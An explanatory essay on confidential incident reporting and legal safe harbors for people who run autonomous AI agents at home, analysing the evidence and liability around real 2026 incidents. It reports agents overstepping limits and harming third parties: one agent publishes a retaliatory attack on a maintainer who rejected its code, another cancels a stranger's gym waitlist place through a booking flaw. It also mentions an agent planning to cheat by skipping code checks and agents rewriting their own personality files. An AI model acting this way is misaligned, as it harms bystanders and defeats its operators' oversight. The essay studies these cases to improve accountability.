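# No-fault reporting and safe harbors for individuals who run autonomous AI agents

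## What is no-fault reporting, and whom would it cover?

No-fault reporting lets people learn from mistakes by ensuring that a person who honestly reports something that went wrong unintentionally is not punished on the basis of that report. The best-known example is in civil aviation. In the United States, NASA collects confidential reports of safety incidents for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes. Private individuals who run AI agents at home have nothing comparable. They also have no employer or compliance office, and usually no duty to tell anyone when an agent does harm.

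Here is an invented example of what such a person might report. Ines runs an AI agent on her laptop that can read her email, edit her calendar and use a web browser. She tells it to tidy next week's calendar and clear anything that clashes. On Tuesday at ten, one of her meetings clashes with a physiotherapy appointment that isn't hers. A stranger whose email address differs from hers by one letter mistyped it when booking, so the clinic sent the confirmation to Ines and her calendar added the appointment automatically. The agent cancels the appointment using the link in the confirmation email. The stranger turns up on Tuesday, finds somebody else in the slot and has to wait five weeks for another. The clinic's records show an ordinary cancellation through a valid link. Ines finds out on Wednesday when she reads the agent's log, and nobody else is in a position to know that software cancelled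 the appointment, or why.

Ines is the *operator*, the private individual who sets up and runs an agent. The *model provider* is the company that makes or serves the AI model on which the agent runs. Ines's software counts as an *autonomous agent* because it takes actions over many steps without her approving each one. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) uses a European Union definition with the same emphasis, in which agents act to fulfill goals rather than isolated tasks. Ines gave her agent a goal, "Tidy my calendar," without listing the steps, and she had not thought of the step that did the damage.

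The cancellation is an *agent incident*, meaning an event in which an agent's actions harmed someone or crossed a limit the agent should have respected. If the agent had only opened the stranger's booking and read the reason for the visit, the stranger would have kept the slot, but the event would still have been an incident because the agent had no right to view the booking. If the clinic's page had required a date of birth before showing anything, and the agent had given up, the event would have been a *near miss*, meaning one that could have become an incident but did not.

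Official definitions are mostly narrower. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, counts an event as an AI incident only if it leads to actual harm, for example to health, property or legal rights. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a "hazard" (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025). Under the EU AI Act, an injury counts as a "serious incident" only if it involves death or serious harm to health. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that some public databases include near misses, but that AI has no widely adopted system for collecting them. A lost physiotherapy slot might barely qualify as an incident under the OECD's wording, but it is worth reporting because other people's agents may receive misdirected confirmations and do the same thing.

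### What a home-run agent consists of

OpenClaw, a free open-source program by Peter Steinberger, is a useful example because researchers have examined it in some detail. It was about two months old when the programmer Willison (2026) noted that over 114,000 people had starred it on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, installed it on a virtual machine and compared copies of the disk before and after each action. They expect such agents to appear often in digital investigations, because people without technical training can now run them. The table lists the parts of an agent like Ines's and who controls each one.

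| Part | In Ines's case | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that interprets her request and picks each next step | The model provider trains and serves it; Ines chooses which one to use |
| Framework | OpenClaw, which passes text to the model and carries out the actions it picks | The project's developers write the code; Ines installs and configures it |
| Instructions | Sunday's request, plus standing files of rules | Ines, though the agent can edit the files |
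| Memory | Notes from earlier sessions, perhaps that she dislikes double bookings | The agent writes most of it; Ines can read and change it |
| Tools | The browser, email and calendar functions | Ines allows or blocks them; outsiders write some of the add-ons |
| Accounts | Her mailbox and calendar | Ines grants access; the companies behind the services can cut it off |

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) describes the model as a component that the operator can swap without changing the code that runs the agent, whether it is an outside service or runs on the operator's own hardware. Where the model runs affects who could reconstruct an incident. An outside provider receives the text that the framework sends to the model and may keep it for a while. If Ines runs the model on her own machine, no provider receives that text.

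Instructions and memory are harder to separate. Both are plain text files in a folder on the operator's computer. According to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*, one file holds operating rules and another holds the agent's persona and boundaries, and the framework loads both at the start of every session. The same folder holds daily notes and a longer-term memory file. Both the operator and the agent can edit all of these files. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) describes the agent updating its own files as it learns from interactions. A line such as "resolve clashes without asking" could therefore have been in Ines's files for weeks without Ines having written it.

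OpenClaw's *Security trust model* warns that an agent can run arbitrary commands, read and write files and, if given access to a messaging channel, send messages to anyone. Under the default settings for a single trusted operator, commands run without approval prompts, which the project calls a deliberate choice. Operators can choose stricter settings, but they exercise most of their control at setup, when the consequences are hard to picture. AI Investigations' *First Hours* (2026), an unsigned guide to handling agent incidents, warns that operators routinely underestimate how much access they have granted.

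Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors, such as training and framework code; contextual factors, such as a vague task or excessive access; and cognitive errors, such as misreading a request. The cancellation in Ines's case plausibly involved all three, as well as a careless booking by the stranger. No-fault reporting covers only what others may do with Ines's account of the incident. It does not require anyone to decide first who was at fault. Ines may well have been careless, and no-fault reporting does not imply otherwise.

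### Five promises behind "no-fault" and "safe harbor"

Gabriel Accascina, a former United Nations official who also flies, describes using the aviation scheme in CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*. Accascina clipped the corner of a restricted airspace after another radio call drowned out part of a controller's message. The pilot reported the error to NASA, which protected the reporter's identity. Prompt filing also brought limited immunity for an inadvertent violation, which would have helped even if the FAA had already identified the aircraft and secrecy was no longer useful.

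There are five such promises to distinguish in Ines's case. The weakest is *confidentiality*, which means the recipient knows who she is, or can reach her, but keeps her identity secret. ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025), a proposal from an American advocacy group, would let contributors reveal their names only to the staff of a reporting hub. An analyst could then call Ines and ask which model she used, or what her memory files contained. The hub would not give the clinic her name, but the clinic might work it out from the email address on the cancelled booking. *De-identification*, which means removing revealing details before anyone stores or shares a report, helps with the hub's own records. A report without the clinic, the date and the address would still contain the lesson about cancellation links.

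With *anonymity*, the recipient does not know who sent the report and so has no name to leak or hand over. But nobody can easily ask Ines a follow-up question. She would also struggle to prove later that she had come forward, so anonymity works poorly with any benefit reserved for people who report, unless she keeps some kind of receipt. People affected by an agent's actions have sometimes offered anonymity themselves. Willison recounts how Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software maintainer whom an agent had attacked in a blog post, invited its unknown operator to contact him, anonymously if they preferred.

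A *use restriction* bars the use of a report as evidence against the reporter but does not restrict other evidence. Suppose an authority wanted to know who had opened a stranger's medical booking. It could not rely on what Ines told the hub, but it could rely on the clinic's server records and, unless the rule also covered it, the original log on her laptop. *Flight Recorders Without Immunity*, from the newsletter TinyFish, raises this concern, pointing out that a plaintiff's lawyer can demand records preserved so that others can learn from them.

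A *penalty waiver* covers the event itself. Whoever has the power to punish promises not to punish a person who reported the event, even if it comes to light by other means. According to the summary in TinyFish's *What the Evidence List Actually Defines*, the FAA waives fines for inadvertent violations that pilots report within ten days, but excludes crimes, accidents, deliberate violations and repeat offenders. Such a waiver is awkward to apply to Ines, who has no license to lose and, unlike a pilot, doesn't answer to a single regulator. A data protection authority might penalize her, or the model provider might close her account, and each can waive only its own penalties.

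None of this stops the stranger from suing. That would take *immunity from civil claims*. The stranger has lost five weeks of treatment and perhaps a fee for the missed appointment. Immunity, unlike the other promises, would make the stranger bear that loss in exchange for a report that mostly benefits other people. The "limited enforcement immunity" that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* mentions in aviation is closer to a penalty waiver. No-fault compensation, which pays victims without proof of blame, is a separate arrangement that could exist with or without a reporting scheme.

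A *safe harbor* is a rule or promise that shields people from stated legal consequences if they meet stated conditions. It might contain a use restriction, a penalty waiver, civil immunity or some mixture, so the protection depends on the specific terms. A reporting scheme can also operate without a safe harbor. In August 2026 a coalition of technology companies and other organizations proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes confidential reports and analysis aimed at learning rather than blame, with existing legal obligations left in place. Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) found no formal safe harbor in the proposal, and TinyFish quotes the draft as stating that "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights." SAFE therefore offers only one of the five promises, confidentiality,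 and even that might not cover Ines because the proposal addresses organizations.

### Three people who could report the same event

The stranger could report the lost appointment to the AIAAIC Repository or the AI Incident Database, two public collections that take submissions from anyone. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) counted 905 incidents in the first and 657 in the second as of May 2024, and noted that neither offers any incentive to report. Victims need little protection from punishment, since they have done nothing wrong, but they lack the knowledge to report well. The stranger knows only that a clinic lost a booking, and has no reason to suspect AI. Ezell and colleagues found that even when an incident reaches such a database, the entry usually lacks the information needed to explain the cause, such as the model's written reasoning.

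With two mailboxes and a test booking page, a researcher could show that a particular agent follows cancellation links in mail meant for somebody else. This would be a report about a product flaw, and it need not involve a victim. Researchers do face legal risk, mainly from the companies whose systems they probe. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) argues that independent evaluation lacks legal protection, and offers wording that developers can adopt to protect good-faith work. Reporting can also be confusing and repetitive. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes developers with several inboxes each, and finders who must file the same report with every company the flaw affects. But channels do exist. OpenClaw, for example, has an address for reporting vulnerabilities and offers finders public credit,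 or anonymity if they prefer.

Ines fits neither role. She knows things that the stranger does not, and unlike the researcher, she would be reporting harm that her own agent did on her instructions and through her accounts. The existing forms do not suit her either. OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* asks operators who are preparing a report to collect "what the attacker sent and what the agent did." The calendar case had no attacker, and it did not obviously involve a vulnerability, since the project treats running commands without approval as intended behavior. Operators have less to hide when they are also the victims, for instance when an agent deletes their own files. The difficult reports are those in which the mistake harmed somebody else. Sidhu and colleagues note that some researchers want private individuals to be able to report voluntarily, but found limited work on how to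 support them.

If Ines keeps quiet, probably nobody will ever find out. Would people in her position report, and what would make them? The natural measure is *uptake*, the share of reportable events that people report. Nobody can calculate it for home-run agents because nobody knows how many reportable events occur. No scheme built for these operators appears to exist as of December 2026, so evidence has to come from people in partly similar positions, such as pilots, hobbyists and security researchers, and any conclusion about Ines is an inference from them. The five promises also address only one obstacle to reporting, the fear of what follows. Legal protection could not have led Ines to report if she had not read the log on Wednesday, because she would not have known about the event.

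## What do operators know that nobody else can see?

Ines is invented, but two real incidents from 2026 give some idea of how much an operator's account is worth. Both involved OpenClaw agents, and in both the operator eventually described what had happened. One agent published an attack on a software developer, who then spent days going through public traces to try to work out why. The other removed a stranger from a gym's waitlist, and the public knows about it only because the operator told people.

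### The MJ Rathbun case

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in Python that is downloaded about 130 million times a month. He explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026) that the project was struggling with a surge of poor code from AI tools and had begun to require that every submission involve a human who understood the change. In February 2026 an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change anyway, and Shambaugh closed the request. His reason, quoted in Gizmodo, was that the task was easy and better left for human newcomers to learn on.

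The agent then published a blog post of about 1,100 words attacking Shambaugh. It had found similar fixes that he had made himself, and the post accused him of hypocrisy, insecurity and prejudice. The agent later posted an apology but left the original post online.

At this stage, outsiders could see what the agent had done but not why. GitHub shows code submissions and comments publicly, so Shambaugh could chart the agent's activity using a method a reader had sent him. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the attack eight hours in. He took this as good evidence that it was running by itself, but the chart could not rule out that someone had told it beforehand to retaliate against anyone who got in its way.

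In the third post of his series on The Shamblog, Shambaugh asked anyone running an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. The operator could stay anonymous, but would have to send him a unique key and then post it from one of the agent's accounts. A reporting scheme could copy this check. He particularly wanted the history of the file that set the agent's personality.

The operator replied anonymously six days after the attack, in a post on the agent's blog. Shambaugh reproduced much of it in the fourth post on The Shamblog. The operator described a "social experiment" to find out whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on a virtual machine with its own accounts, which kept the operator's personal data out of its reach. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company had seen everything the agent did. On the operator's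 instructions, the agent had set up scheduled tasks for itself to check for mentions, look for projects, submit code, and answer comments. It also kept a blog so that the operator could read about its work instead of getting messages.

The operator's messages were mostly five or ten words long. When the agent passed on a comment from a maintainer, the operator usually answered, "you respond, dont ask me." The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it was posted. When the agent reported the criticism that followed, the operator told it to act more professionally and apparently said nothing else.

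The reply included a copy of the personality file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God." Its instructions were to have strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, and not to be an asshole. Nothing in the file called for attacking anyone, and Shambaugh thought it remarkably ordinary compared with the elaborate tricks people normally need to make a model misbehave.

Nobody else could have supplied this information, and outsiders can check very little of it. Posting on the agent's blog showed that the writer controlled the account, but not that the story was true. The operator provided no logs and could have invented or edited the personality file. Even an honest operator might have shared the wrong version, because the agent kept running for six days after the attack and was free to edit the file. The operator did not explain in the reply why they had left it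 running. The denial includes the words "I did tell it what to say," presumably with a "not" missing. A saved copy of the messages would have settled what the operator meant.

Shambaugh estimated a 75 percent chance that the agent had acted autonomously, a 20 percent chance that the operator had directed or approved the attack, and a 5 percent chance that a human had posed as an AI. These are one person's estimates, and he was the victim, but he explained his reasons in detail. Two long posts had appeared too quickly for a person to have written them, and they had the factual errors and stylistic habits of AI text. The operator's reply had spelling mistakes, a wandering style, and curly apostrophes where the agent used straight ones. But the operator had an obvious motive to play down their involvement and could have messaged the agent at any point in the 59 hours.

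The 75 percent covers two different possibilities. The operator may have written a combative personality and then neglected the agent, or the agent may have gradually made its own personality combative. The operator did not know when two of the more belligerent lines were added to the file. Shambaugh had asked for the edit history, which might have shown who added them, but the reply contained only one version of the file.

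Shambaugh, whom the agent had attacked, asked its operator to shut it down, and its GitHub account became inactive. The operator's anonymity depended partly on Shambaugh, who had found clues to their location and demographic but chose not to publish them because he did not want a witch hunt.

### The gym waitlist

Andrew, an Australian who works for a company that sells AI products to businesses, was tired of booking popular gym classes, so he gave the job to an OpenClaw agent running on Anthropic's Claude. The agent found that it could book classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew, then fourth on a waitlist, asked whether it could move him to the top. The agent answered that it had already cancelled the place of the person at the front, as a test, so he was now third. The fullest account is in The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*.

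Andrew told the agent to undo this, but it couldn't. The booking software checked whether a user had the right to make a booking or join a waitlist, but not whether the person cancelling a reservation owned it. So the agent could remove a stranger but not put them back, and the stranger would have to rejoin at the end of the queue.

Around April 2026, Andrew published an account on an AI company's website, *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*. It was mostly about what the episode implied for Mythos, a more capable model that Anthropic had just announced. Andrew wrote that the agent could cancel other members' reservations, but didn't mention that it had cancelled one. The public learned of the cancellation on 10 August, when the Australian broadcaster ABC News ran the first news report of the case. Dozens of outlets followed within a day. Andrew has reportedly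 since deleted his post.

He reported the flaw to the company behind the booking software in an email that the agent drafted at his request and he approved. It is unclear whether anyone told the gym. Nobody appears to have told the person who lost their place, whom the agent's messages identify only by a user number. The Next Web reports that the software company told the ABC it does not discuss specific security matters, but Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* reports that the company did not respond. The software firm Conduction notes on its blog that the coverage leaves open whether anyone fixed the flaw. The only clear official response was a notice published on 11 August by the Australian government's cybersecurity agency, ASD (2026), which used the case to warn that agents may achieve a goal through loopholes the user never approved.

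Some people doubt that it happened. Information Age quotes the most popular comment in a Reddit discussion, whose author distrusted Andrew's claims about AI because Andrew sells it. Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, told the same outlet that the latest models from the top laboratories usually refuse to do such things. The behavior is at least plausible, though. ClawBeat's *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit* (2026) summarizes tests in which a security firm rebuilt the flaw on an artificial booking site and the model canceled another member's booking in two runs.

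People who accept the story still disagree about the order of events. The security researcher Florian Roth argued that Andrew had invited the cancellation by asking for first place when there was no legitimate way to get it. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) also puts his request before the cancellation. According to The Next Web, the ABC reported that the cancellation came first. The order affects how much blame Andrew deserves, and perhaps who is liable. The agent's log, if Andrew still has it, should contain the times of the request and the cancellation.

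### Who holds which evidence

These disputes are about causes, and the framework by Ezell and colleagues is useful here because it connects possible causes to the evidence that would test them. An investigator starts with the three groups of factors (system, contextual and cognitive) and uses them to generate hypotheses about the incident. The investigator then looks for three kinds of information:

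- activity logs, which can include the user's prompts and the model's written reasoning
- documentation of the system, and access to it
- details of the tools the agent used

An agent's written reasoning can be especially revealing. In one test the paper cites, an OpenAI agent's reasoning included a plan to cheat by skipping checks on its code.

Ezell and colleagues recommend that some of this information go into incident reports, and that developers and deployers keep the rest for investigators who request it. A company can set a policy for keeping logs, but a private operator can delete the virtual machine on the evening of the incident. The table applies the framework to the four parties who might hold evidence. Its division of evidence among them is an inference from how OpenClaw works and from what has become public in each case.

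| Holder | Evidence they may have | MJ Rathbun | Gym waitlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Instruction and memory files, messages to the agent, logs of its actions, which model ran when | One version of the personality file and a few quoted messages; no logs | Some WhatsApp messages, which the ABC published; no full log |
| Model provider | Text sent to the model and its output, for as long as the company keeps them | Several unnamed companies, each with a part | Anthropic, which did not respond to the ABC |
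| Platform | Requests from the agent's account, with times | GitHub's record, much of it public | The booking company's server records, unpublished |
| Victim | The harm, and anything the agent sent them | The attack and the exchange that led to it | Perhaps only a missing place on a waitlist |

Victims differ greatly in what they can contribute. Shambaugh had experimented with agents himself, recognized at once that he was dealing with one, and had the time and skill to investigate. He calls himself a uniquely well-prepared target. The person on the waitlist may not have noticed a problem, or may have assumed it was a glitch.

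The framework points to several causes in the gym case. A tool had a security hole. The task was open-ended, since "move me to the top" doesn't specify how. And the agent seems to have misjudged the situation when it cancelled a real person's place as a test without first checking whether it could undo the cancellation. Once the booking company knew about the security hole, it could fix it without Andrew's help. But its server records would probably show one member's account cancelling another member's place, which looks just like a person cheating. The company would need Andrew's log or Anthropic's records to learn that an agent had done it and what its reasoning was beforehand.

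In the Rathbun case, the possible causes include the standing order to blog without review, the choice of model, and a misreading of a routine rejection as prejudice. The personality file is harder to categorize because it works as part of the system but also reflects the task that one operator had in mind. Ezell and colleagues accept such overlaps and advise choosing whichever category best helps to find a remedy. Here the remedy depends on who wrote the file's belligerent lines. If the operator did, clearer warnings to operators might help. If the agent did, the framework's developers could require a person's approval before an agent changes its own personality. That would matter to many other operators too, because OpenClaw's default file encourages such changes. The evidence that could show who wrote the lines was on the operator's virtual machine.

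Complete records do not guarantee an explanation either. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made one of its models excessively flattering. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI, which had the training data, the code and the test results. An operator's files would narrow down the possible explanations for an incident but would not always identify the cause.

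### When the provider cannot fill the gap

If an agent always uses the same outside model, the model's provider may have nearly as much information as the operator. The model does not retain earlier requests, so the framework has to keep sending it the relevant files, the recent conversation and the results of its latest actions. Anthropic could have received an almost complete record of Andrew's evening this way. But it would need a reason to look and would need to know which customer and hour to check, and a report from the operator would provide both.

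Switching providers splits this account among several companies. Each company that served MJ Rathbun would have received the personality file as it stood during its own sessions, along with whatever the agent was doing at the time. One of them may have received the exchange in which the model composed the attack, but nobody outside knows which one, and the company itself may not know. An investigator would first have to ask the operator which company's records to search. Cost is a common reason to switch, so switching does not imply that an operator has something to hide. The Next Web reports that Anthropic cut Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in April because of the expense.

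With an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, there may be no provider to ask. Shambaugh writes that commercial chatbots often refused to discuss his case, but that such safeguards do nothing about open models on personal computers, which he says are already widespread. If one of those had written the attack, GitHub would still have had a record of the agent's public actions, but the instructions, reasoning and private messages would have existed only on the operator's machine.

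Agents can also describe their own history, but their accounts are a poor substitute for the operator's. In one comment, MJ Rathbun wrote that its operator had told it to stop wasting time on arguments with maintainers. It also wrote that it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance. A language model can fluently explain events it has no record of, so an investigator would have to check such comments against the files.

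The operator may be the only person with access to all the evidence and still not know what happened. MJ Rathbun's operator skimmed a blog, sent the agent a few words at a time and could not explain why it had attacked anyone. A confidential interview alone might have revealed little more than the public reply did. The files and logs would have been more useful than the operator's memory, provided the operator had saved them before the agent changed them.

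### How many operators there are, and what they post

Most public figures on home-run agents don't count operators. Willison noted 114,000 GitHub stars for OpenClaw in early 2026, but a star means only that an account bookmarked the project, and people can install it without starring it. The figure is also old for a project that The Next Web calls the fastest-growing in GitHub's history. If, purely for illustration, one in ten of those accounts belonged to someone who ran an agent at home, there would have been more than 11,000 operators within about two months of the program's release.

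Counting agents by their online activity can also mislead, because humans sometimes pose as bots. Shambaugh cites an early Tsinghua University study of Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents, which estimated that such humans produced 54 percent of the activity there. Axios writes that there could soon be billions of agents, but most people have never used one, according to a WIRED article that The Next Web cites. These figures suggest that the people who run agents are a small minority of the public but could still number many thousands.

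Some operators already report in public, with no scheme to protect them. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave his OpenClaw agent access to his text messages. He told Bloomberg Law that it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed other contacts (*AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages*, 2026). Ezell and colleagues cite a 2024 social media post by Buck Shlegeris about an agent that had remote access to a user's computer and left it unusable. Accounts like these usually show what access the operator had granted and what went wrong. They are less reliable on technical details, which can also disappear. Steinberger remarked in August that nobody had specified which version of Claude Andrew was using. Andrew's own post had identified it as Opus 4.6, but he reportedly took the post down.

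Other incidents come to light because the agent was working in public and someone caught it. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an agent named Tom that wrote articles until Wikipedia's editors banned it. Tom then complained about the editors on its blog. According to Gizmodo, the agent wrote there that someone had told it to edit Wikipedia, but that it chose the articles and made the changes without human approval. This is the agent's own account, and it has the same weaknesses as MJ Rathbun's.

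Incident databases inherit these gaps because they draw on the same public material. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642*, the entry on the gym, consists of two items, Andrew's post and the ABC's article. It dates the incident to 30 April. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), the corresponding entry in an OECD monitor, is dated 10 August, when the press found out. If Andrew had kept quiet, there would probably be no entry in either. The AI Incident Database also prints his full name, although the ABC used only his first name.

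Public posts therefore overrepresent events that happened in the open, that also harmed the operator, or that make a good story. They are likely to omit near misses, which rarely interest anyone, and they cannot include harms the operator never noticed. Ines's cancelled appointment would also be missing, since telling people about it would only embarrass her.

Andrew's two accounts suggest that a public post can also leave out the most important part of an event. In April he volunteered the security flaw, the disclosure email and his thoughts on where AI was heading, but didn't mention the stranger. He may have thought the cancellation was minor, since he later told the ABC that it was "not the end of the world." If the skeptics are right, there may have been no cancellation. But if the ABC's version is correct, anyone collecting incidents from operators' posts that spring would have recorded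 this one as a case where an agent found a flaw and nobody was harmed.

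## What does an operator risk by reporting?

When Ines reports the cancelled appointment, she reveals that she ran the agent and what she knew when it acted. Outsiders usually lack both facts, and almost every claim against her would depend on at least one of them. Her risk depends on where she lives and what her agent did. "The agent did it" is also a much stronger defense against some claims than others.

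### Computer-misuse law

The main American hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 (CFAA), makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization, or to go beyond the access one has, and obtain information. It covers any computer used in or affecting interstate commerce, which in practice means almost any computer connected to the internet.

Three further offenses concern damage, which the Act defines as any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, so deleting somebody's booking might well qualify. The most serious requires intent to cause the damage. The other two require intentional access without authorization. One of these also requires recklessness about the damage, while the other requires no particular state of mind about it. Someone who breaks in intentionally can therefore commit either offense without meaning to cause damage, but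 carelessly letting a break-in happen is not enough.

A first offense of obtaining information normally carries up to a year in prison. Reckless damage carries up to five years if it causes one of several listed harms, including a loss of at least $5,000 within a year or the modification or impairment of anyone's medical treatment. Victims can also sue under the Act if the violation involves either of these two harms, so a patient or clinic would not necessarily need to show a $5,000 loss.

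Ines's best answer is that she did not intend any access. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Justice Department policy requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant "was aware of the facts" that made the access unauthorized. The defendant must have been aware of them at the time, and Ines did not know about the booking until the day after the stranger missed the appointment. Following a valid link in an email sent to her also may not count as unauthorized access at all. "The agent did it" is not a formal defense here, but it can explain why the prosecution cannot prove intent.

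Former prosecutors took a similar view when companies disclosed in summer 2026 that their agents had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the present law. Kiran Raj, another former Justice Department official, said in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) that it would be hard to attribute an agent's intentions to the company running it. The FBI's director suggested at a congressional hearing that the bureau would focus on people who create models to commit crimes.

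These comments help Ines more than they help Andrew, the gym member. A prosecutor might argue that Andrew knew there was no permitted way to move up the waitlist when he asked to do so. That argument would depend on his messages to the agent, which a good incident report would include.

Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) describes the case of Robert Morris, who was convicted under the CFAA after his self-spreading program took down parts of the early internet in 1988. Morris did not mean to cause the damage, but he had deliberately released a program designed to enter other people's machines. An operator who tells an agent to get into a system is closer to Morris than to Ines.

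Ignorance may also become a weaker excuse. The attorney Elimu Kajunju argued to Johnson that after a second, third or fourth incident, AI companies can no longer say they did not know their agents could do such things. This seems to overstate present law, because knowing that agents sometimes break into systems is different from knowing that a particular agent is entering a particular system without permission. The argument is stronger against an operator who has already reported an incident. If Ines leaves her agent's settings alone and it cancels another stranger's appointment on Friday, her own report will show that she had been warned.

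The most informative lawsuit of 2026 for private operators is Amazon's suit against Perplexity, although no private operator was a defendant. Perplexity's browser includes an agent that shops in customers' Amazon accounts. On August 4, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, found that Amazon was unlikely to win under the CFAA because the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The court described the agent, however advanced, as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The court left its ruling in place on September 10, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

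The ruling thus protects the company by treating the access as the user's, though it did not find that any user had broken the law. The judges worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary people to criminal liability for using agents, and they applied the rule that courts should read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favor. But in a comment on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where users stand if Perplexity is not liable.

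Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the ruling is preliminary and depends heavily on the facts. Perplexity's agent worked through the user's own computer and did specific tasks, and the court acknowledged that a more autonomous agent might lead to a different result. An OpenClaw agent at home also works through the operator's computer, but it makes many more choices on its own. The ruling therefore does not settle whether Ines "intentionally accesses" a website that her agent chose to visit without telling her.

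Congress may change the law. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators," according to *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026). The debate behind the bill is about companies, but the phrase also fits Ines well, so her legal risk would depend heavily on how the bill defines it.

British law leads to a similar result for Ines. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits the basic offense by causing a computer to perform a function with the intent to gain access to a program or data, if the access is unauthorized and the person knows that at the time. A more serious offense covers reckless impairment of a computer or its data, but it also requires the person to know that the act is unauthorized. Ines lacked the knowledge that both offenses require. However, the intent does not have to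 be directed at any particular computer, so an operator who tells an agent to find a way in somewhere could not avoid liability by arguing that the agent picked the target.

### Negligence

A negligence claim fits most agent incidents better than a hacking charge, because it doesn't require proof that the operator intended anything. The stranger would have to show that Ines had a duty to take reasonable care, that she failed to take it, that her failure caused the harm, and that the law compensates that kind of harm.

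Suppose Ines lives in California. Section 1714.46 of the state's civil code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, applies to any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that is alleged to have caused harm. That wording is broad enough to cover individuals. In a civil case, such a defendant may not argue as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

The rule is narrower than it may sound. Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claim, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill that created the rule, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). Two business groups had objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about an AI system, even if it was relevant to causation or someone else's fault. The final text addresses this by letting defendants present evidence on causation, whether the harm was foreseeable,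 and the comparative fault of others.

Ines could therefore argue that a reasonable person would not have expected a stranger's appointment to appear in her calendar. She could add that the stranger mistyped the address and that the clinic let anyone with the link cancel. The stranger's lawyer would reply that Ines let software control her email and calendar, told it to clear anything that clashed, and did not ask it to check with her first. The dispute would be about how Ines set up and supervised the agent, and her own report would probably be the best available description of that.

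The defense that California took away probably wasn't working. The Senate committee found no defendant who had used it successfully. It cited an attempt by Air Canada, whose chatbot had given a passenger wrong information about a discount. The airline told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay the passenger about 800 Canadian dollars.

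Foreseeability is harder. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) warns that autonomous systems can behave in ways that neither their developers nor the people deploying them can foresee, and that courts may struggle as a result. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, is more confident in existing law, arguing that tort law, the law of civil wrongs, needs only targeted refinements and has faced comparable problems before. For example, courts in medical malpractice cases already have to decide whether a treatment made a difference when the patient might not have recovered anyway. If Herbosch is right, a court would probably treat Ines much like anyone else whose equipment did something unexpected.

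In practice, the small size of many claims may protect her more than any of this. Courts are often reluctant to award negligence damages for inconvenience or purely financial loss, and few lawyers would take a case about a missed physiotherapy appointment. She would be more exposed if the five-week delay had left the stranger with a lasting injury.

### Defamation, lost accounts and public shaming

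Unlike Ines's agent, MJ Rathbun's wrote about a person, so defamation law may apply. In the United States, a private person suing for defamation generally has to show that the defendant published a false statement of fact about them to others, that it harmed their reputation, and that the defendant was at least negligent about whether it was true. Public figures have to show that the defendant knew the statement was false or seriously doubted that it was true. Much of the post accused Shambaugh of things such as hypocrisy and insecurity, which a court might treat as opinion rather than fact. Under English law, the person suing does not have to prove negligence, but they must show that the statement caused or is likely to cause serious harm to their reputation.

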